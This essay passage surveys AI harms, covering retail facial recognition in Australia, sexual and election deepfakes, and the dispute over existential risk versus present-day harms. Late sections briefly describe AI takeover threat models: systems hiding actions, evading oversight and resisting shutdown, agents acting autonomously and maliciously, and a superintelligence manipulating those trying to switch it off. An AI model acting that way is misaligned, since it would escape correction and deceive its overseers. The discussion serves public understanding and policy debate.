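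The commissioner, Carly Kind, did not appeal. In *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision*, published by the national privacy regulator (OAIC), she says the ruling sets a high bar and that retailers should not treat it as "a green light". Her office has since updated its guidance, which still requires shops to justify each use separately. The law therefore does not allow the free-for-all that Vladimirova warned of, though much depends on how strictly the regulator checks what shops believe to be necessary.

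Kmart, a discount department store chain, will be the next test. It used facial recognition in 28 stores from 2020 to 2022 to catch people making fraudulent refund claims, according to KHQ Lawyers' *No more reason to misunderstand facial recognition rules in Australia*. Kind ruled against it in August 2025. She accepted that Kmart had good reason to suspect fraud, but found that it could not reasonably believe the scanning was necessary to deal with it, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Facial recognition in the spotlight again*. The tribunal will hear Kmart's case in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. A win for Kmart would extend the Bunnings reasoning from violence to financial loss, which is much closer to what Vladimirova fears.

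### Sexual deepfakes

Julian Koplin, a bioethicist, and Neera Bhatia, a health-law scholar, examine the law and ethics of sexual deepfakes in *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them* (The Conversation, 2026). Since 2024, Australia's criminal code has treated sharing a sexual deepfake without consent like sharing a real image. Koplin and Bhatia point out that the code has no separate offence for making a deepfake. Many of the tools run online, and it is unclear whether sending them data and receiving an image back counts as transmitting sexual material.

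They also ask why making such an image for private use would be wrong, given that few people condemn private sexual fantasies. Koplin and Bhatia reject the usual answer, that it invades the person's privacy, because the software has no information about what the person looks like undressed and only produces a plausible body. They add that treating the image as a real exposure could make victims feel worse. They argue that making it is wrong because a deepfake can so vividly distort how others see someone, and because it causes severe distress.

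They call the distress alone sufficient reason to condemn these tools. Distress is a reason not to share an image or let the person find out about it, but it doesn't apply if the person never finds out. For that case they need their other argument, about people's interest in how others depict them. The risk that the file will leak, which a fantasy doesn't carry, would also support their view.

Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne. Seven percent said that, since they turned 18, someone had used AI to make or alter an intimate image of them without consent, shared such an image, or threatened to release one. Almost 87% of those people reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances.

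Men reported this abuse more often than women (10.2% against 3.8%), though women reported more harmful effects, including fear for their safety. The survey relies on people's own reports, so it misses victims who do not know that an image exists. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2% of people surveyed admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. That figure comes from a survey of similar size in the same three countries, apparently the same survey.

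The pattern is very different among politicians. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked*, audited the online exposure of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography, or about one in 14 women and one in 500 men. These results do not necessarily contradict Henry's, because Shultz looked for material online, while Henry also counted threats and images that may never have become public. Neither study establishes the gender ratio for all deepfake abuse.

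Shultz also found that exposure was no lower in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes, and blames weak enforcement. More than a month after one large deepfake site was seized, Google searches still returned 47 records from it. So closing the gap that Koplin and Bhatia identify would probably not be enough by itself. Most current laws are enforced only after someone has found and reported an image, and people can now make these images with software on their own computers.

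### Deepfakes and voters

A faked video can harm a politician without changing anyone's vote. Election deepfakes are easy to make. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026) found that people also do badly, with 58.7% of participants believing that synthetic videos were real. Participants who said they knew deepfakes well were no better at spotting them.

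It is less clear whether a convincing video does more damage than a written lie. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, political deepfakes persuaded over 40% of a representative American sample that invented scandals had happened, but fake headlines and audio worked just as well. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), an experiment with 443 people, found that homemade deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%, but were not consistently more effective than plain text.

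Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found otherwise in an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos about sex, corruption or prejudice scandals damaged politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not, and journalists' fact checks reduced the damage. The disagreement matters for policy because, if text works as well as video, rules aimed only at deepfakes would leave most political deception unregulated.

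In all these experiments, researchers showed people a fake and then asked what they thought. In a real campaign, many voters would never see it, and others would see a denial at the same time or have already made up their minds. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet*, conclude that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many had predicted, partly because mass persuasion is difficult. Their evidence predates the tools that the Brennan Center tested, and it does not rule out a well-timed fake deciding a close race. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, researchers who ran experiments in the United States and the Netherlands recommend testing deepfakes during live campaigns to see how voters weigh them against other news.

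## Present-day harms and the dispute over existential risk

Some academics argue that harms such as biased scores and deepfakes deserve more attention than the fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Board members of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, made that case in a 2023 article for The Conversation. In May of that year, more than 100 AI professors and several company executives had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

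The board members list ten problems they think should come first. Algorithms manipulate people's behaviour and opinions, and they entrench discrimination. Companies reveal little about their models, train them on people's data without consent or payment, and depend on poorly paid workers, many in developing countries, to label data and correct outputs. Data centres have a large carbon footprint. Generative systems produce believable falsehoods, and large models make mistakes and can be deceived. AI displaces jobs, and a few companies control it.

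They argue that the public debate over extinction diverts attention from documented harms, leaves out much of the research community, and spreads unnecessary panic. But they also write that it is not their place to say people "cannot, or should not, worry about the more exotic risks".

To put superintelligence in context, they mention the 3.6 billion people who are highly vulnerable to climate change, the roughly one billion who live on less than a dollar a day, and the two billion affected by conflict. But a biased hiring tool also looks minor beside a billion people in extreme poverty, so this comparison cannot establish that present-day AI harms should come before existential risk.

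### Two claims that need separating

Articles like this one often combine two logically independent claims, that existential risk from AI is improbable and that discussing it draws attention away from present-day harms.

Calling extinction risk from AI a "distraction" from present-day harms assumes that it matters less than they do. If the chance of extinction were 10%, a parliament with time for only one AI bill might address that risk and leave welfare algorithms alone. This would divert attention from present-day harms, but it might be the right choice. A hospital that moves nurses from routine checks to an epidemic also diverts resources, but few people would say the epidemic distracted it. Even if AI could never cause extinction, talking about the risk might do no damage, because worried readers might support stricter rules for all AI.

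Some critics make only the first claim or a version of it. Freethink's 2023 article *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* objects that the warnings don't describe a specific route to extinction and so leave people with "a generic sense of alarm".

*Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Its title refers to the idea that a bigger potential disaster needs less evidence to deserve attention. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to eight million deaths.

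However, that calculation needs a probability that nobody has measured. Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold but unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points, according to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026). People who call the risk remote have no measured probability either.

### The case for the distraction argument

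Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), a group of ethicists, develop the argument most fully in *AI and the falling sky*. They compare talk of AI catastrophe to a Buddhist tale in which a hare mistakes a falling fruit for the end of the world and starts a stampede.

Jecker and colleagues first object to who is warning about existential risk. AI companies profit from AI, so they have a conflict of interest when they lead debates about its ethics. Jecker and colleagues cite a Stanford report finding that authors with industry ties published 71% more on AI ethics than academics did. That suggests industry influence, but it doesn't show that those authors wrote about extinction, since the figure would also include industry papers on bias.

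Suspicion of extinction warnings has outlasted the 2023 debate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. His statement came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people saw it as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios also notes that prominent researchers had given similar warnings for years. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, still describes extinction as a story the industry has imposed.

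Jecker and colleagues also argue that dramatic risks attract headlines and then get too much weight. Their last main objection, about fairness, is that many of the loudest warnings come from technology leaders and longtermists (who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority), and neither group represents humanity as a whole. Jecker said in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the industry "don't need to personally worry" about an algorithm refusing them a job or a loan.

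Jecker and colleagues' best evidence of a real trade-off is a concession they attribute to the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, that his view directs resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. But a trade-off with poverty relief, such as malaria nets, does not show that work on algorithmic bias loses out as well. The paper gives good reasons to expect attention to shift but does not measure whether it did.

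Jecker and colleagues want people to take existential risk seriously alongside present-day harms, AI's benefits, and other threats such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections. They think it is inconsistent to halt AI development over existential risk while doing little about those other threats.

### Two replies

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two doctoral researchers who helped write the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures, answered the distraction argument in TIME that year. They argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present-day and future harms have common causes. One cause is that engineers cannot reliably make AI do what they intend. For example, an American health system tried to allocate care by need but used past spending as a stand-in, which discriminated against Black patients because less money had been spent on them. The other is pressure to deploy systems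 quickly, with little accountability when they fail. Brauner and Chan cite the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud on the basis of AI risk profiles.

Robodebt fits only the second cause, because its software did what officials had designed it to do. Shared causes also mean only that some work helps with both problems. Researchers and regulators can still compete for the same money, and Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

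Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the distraction argument premise by premise. As they reconstruct it, the argument is that talk of existential risk distracts from present-day harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies keep the focus on future risks, and leading politicians to legislate for future systems.

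They find little support for any of this. ChatGPT's release is a simpler explanation for the growth in investment, and would also explain the growth in fear. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down risks. The argument also fits poorly with Californian politics, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

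The distraction argument can hold without these four effects, though, as long as attention is limited and an hour a committee spends on extinction is an hour not spent on welfare software. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, but they concede that some trade-offs probably exist. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Uuk also has an interest in the outcome, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

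### Evidence on crowding out

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument through three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

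Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, in points on each scale. A dash means the paper gives no result for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
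| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance labels account for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested. Only the result for impact in the second study supports the distraction argument. That result disappeared in the third study, which was larger and which the researchers designed partly to check earlier findings. Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

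These results also bear on the ELLIS charge about panic. Reading five alarming headlines modestly raised people's rating of AI's capability for existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but a few headlines cannot reproduce the effect of years of coverage. Separate ratings also make it easier to find no trade-off between the two dangers, because a participant can rate both highly, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page.

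Swoboda and colleagues also rely on an online review from late 2023, which assembled five strands of evidence:

- **Policy:** President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. However, three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk.
- **Searches:** Google searches for most critics of present-day AI harms, and for their organisations, held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023.
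- **Followers:** those critics gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- **Funding:** the Ford and MacArthur foundations kept giving to groups that work on present-day harms. In August 2023 Ford awarded one of them, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years.
- **Environmentalism:** the reviewer asked whether concern about climate change had drawn attention away from air pollution, and reached no firm answer.

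The reviewer, who works in AI governance and leans towards the existential-risk side, called each strand of evidence weak on its own. The statistical model behind the search results left out other likely influences, and foundations can take months to decide on a grant. The reviewer also came to think the question mattered less than the size of the risks.

Neither the experiments nor the review can show what happened to funding or legislation overall. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions minutes after people had read some headlines. The review covered several months and could not establish what foundations would have given, or what laws parliaments would have passed, if nobody had warned of extinction. A new law on deepfakes shows only that these warnings did not crowd out all action on present-day harms.

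A better test may now be possible because attention to existential risk has fallen and risen again. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described in March how the subject had faded since 2023, but existential risk returned to the headlines in September. Researchers could compare grants and parliamentary time in periods of high and low attention, though they would have to allow for other changes in AI.

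### What AI researchers worry about

A University College London survey gives some support to the ELLIS charge that the debate leaves out much of the research community. Ananya Karanam describes the survey, in which AI researchers in more than 90 countries were asked what worried them most about AI, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Of 3,718 responses, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use and 8.8% misinformation.

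But only 4.5% mentioned bias and 4.0% privacy, both of which are on the ELLIS list. Anyone who concludes from the 3.4% figure that researchers are not concerned about extinction would have to conclude much the same about discrimination. Another 4.0% mentioned the alignment or control of AI, which is closely related to extinction. The survey also asked for people's greatest worry, not how likely they thought each outcome was. In an earlier survey cited by Hoes and Gilardi, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. A researcher could easily give that estimate and still name misinformation as the bigger worry.

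### Other views in The Conversation

The Conversation has published differing views on existential risk. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor of innovation at UNSW Sydney, takes the danger seriously in an article supporting a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. She argues that people can have medical breakthroughs and personalised education without building an uncontrollable system that could decide humanity's fate.

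In October 2025 the Australian edition asked five academics, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). Three said no and two said yes. An editor chose the five, so the split is weak evidence of wider academic opinion, and their reasons divide them differently than their answers do.

Aaron Snoswell said that AI does not pose an existential risk. He called current systems "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that imitate language without understanding it, and said that all AI risks come from human choices. Niusha Shafiabady said that AI does pose an existential risk, because leading models were rapidly gaining general abilities, which made large-scale misuse more likely and could erode human control. Simon Coghlan agreed with Snoswell, and argued that talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms, namely biased automated decisions, job losses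 and copyright infringement.

The other two gave opposite answers for similar reasons. Sarah Vivienne Bentley said no because any threat would come from people, not machines. Seyedali Mirjalili said yes, but he was more worried about people using AI to destroy civilisation, through weapons and surveillance, than about AI taking over by itself.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that fixing human failings would prevent many disasters. But they argue that if every careless decision by a developer counts as a human failing, the claim that human failings are the real danger is true of any technology and gives no reason to ignore AI takeover. People would still need to study how a takeover might happen to know which failings to fix.

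Snoswell, one of the panellists who rejected existential risk, declared that he had belonged to a team with OpenAI research funding, which had since ended. His is only one case, but it shows that researchers who have had industry funding do not always warn of extinction.

### The claim that all AI is narrow

The ELLIS board members wrote in 2023 that "All AI systems today are narrow AI", meaning systems that perform specific tasks, and they included ChatGPT. That description no longer fits the leading models of late 2026, which can write software, prove new mathematical theorems and carry out long tasks as agents. Coghlan's 2025 statement that language models lack a reliable capacity for logical understanding also quickly became outdated.

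This does not make today's systems "general AI" by the board members' definition, which also refers to consciousness. But a system could be dangerous without being conscious, and their scheme has no category for one that is very capable across many fields but unreliable in some.

Wider abilities do not establish existential risk either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have already acted autonomously and maliciously. The board members therefore need new evidence for their argument that superintelligence is remote, since they can no longer base it on the narrowness of current AI.

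### Where the two sides agree and where they part

Both sides want people outside the companies to examine AI systems. Brauner and Chan call for independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch a model that evades human control. Shafiabady wants independent evaluation and testing before release. The ELLIS board members complain about the lack of transparency and want the people most affected to help design solutions. Brauner and Chan note that people who depend on welfare have had little say in its automation. Peter Hall writes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts who do not share the fear of extinction also want tighter oversight, because of incidents already on record.

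Another common demand is that a person be able to overrule or stop a system. Mirjalili wants mandatory human oversight in high-risk military uses, Brauner and Chan want it for critical decisions generally, and critics of Australia's aged-care algorithm want assessors to be able to change its results. Aged-care assessors need only legal authority to do this, but stopping a highly capable agent might be technically difficult. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could switch off a superintelligence, since it could foresee the attempt and manipulate those in charge. They put more hope in decisions made before anyone builds one, which is close to Williams's position.

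The agreement also weakens when money is short. An audit office with ten staff might have to choose between checking whether welfare software wrongly flags people and checking whether a new model can hide its actions from its developers, because the two jobs need different experts. Lawmakers face a similar choice. A rule limited to the largest models would have missed a program as simple as Robodebt's, and a rule about fair scoring would not require anyone to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

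Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that advanced AI could pose extreme risks but puts more urgent harms first, because researchers have limited resources. Brauner and Chan want work on both to begin now. Even if AI that surpasses human abilities is 20 years away, they argue, that leaves little time to build the international institutions needed to govern it.
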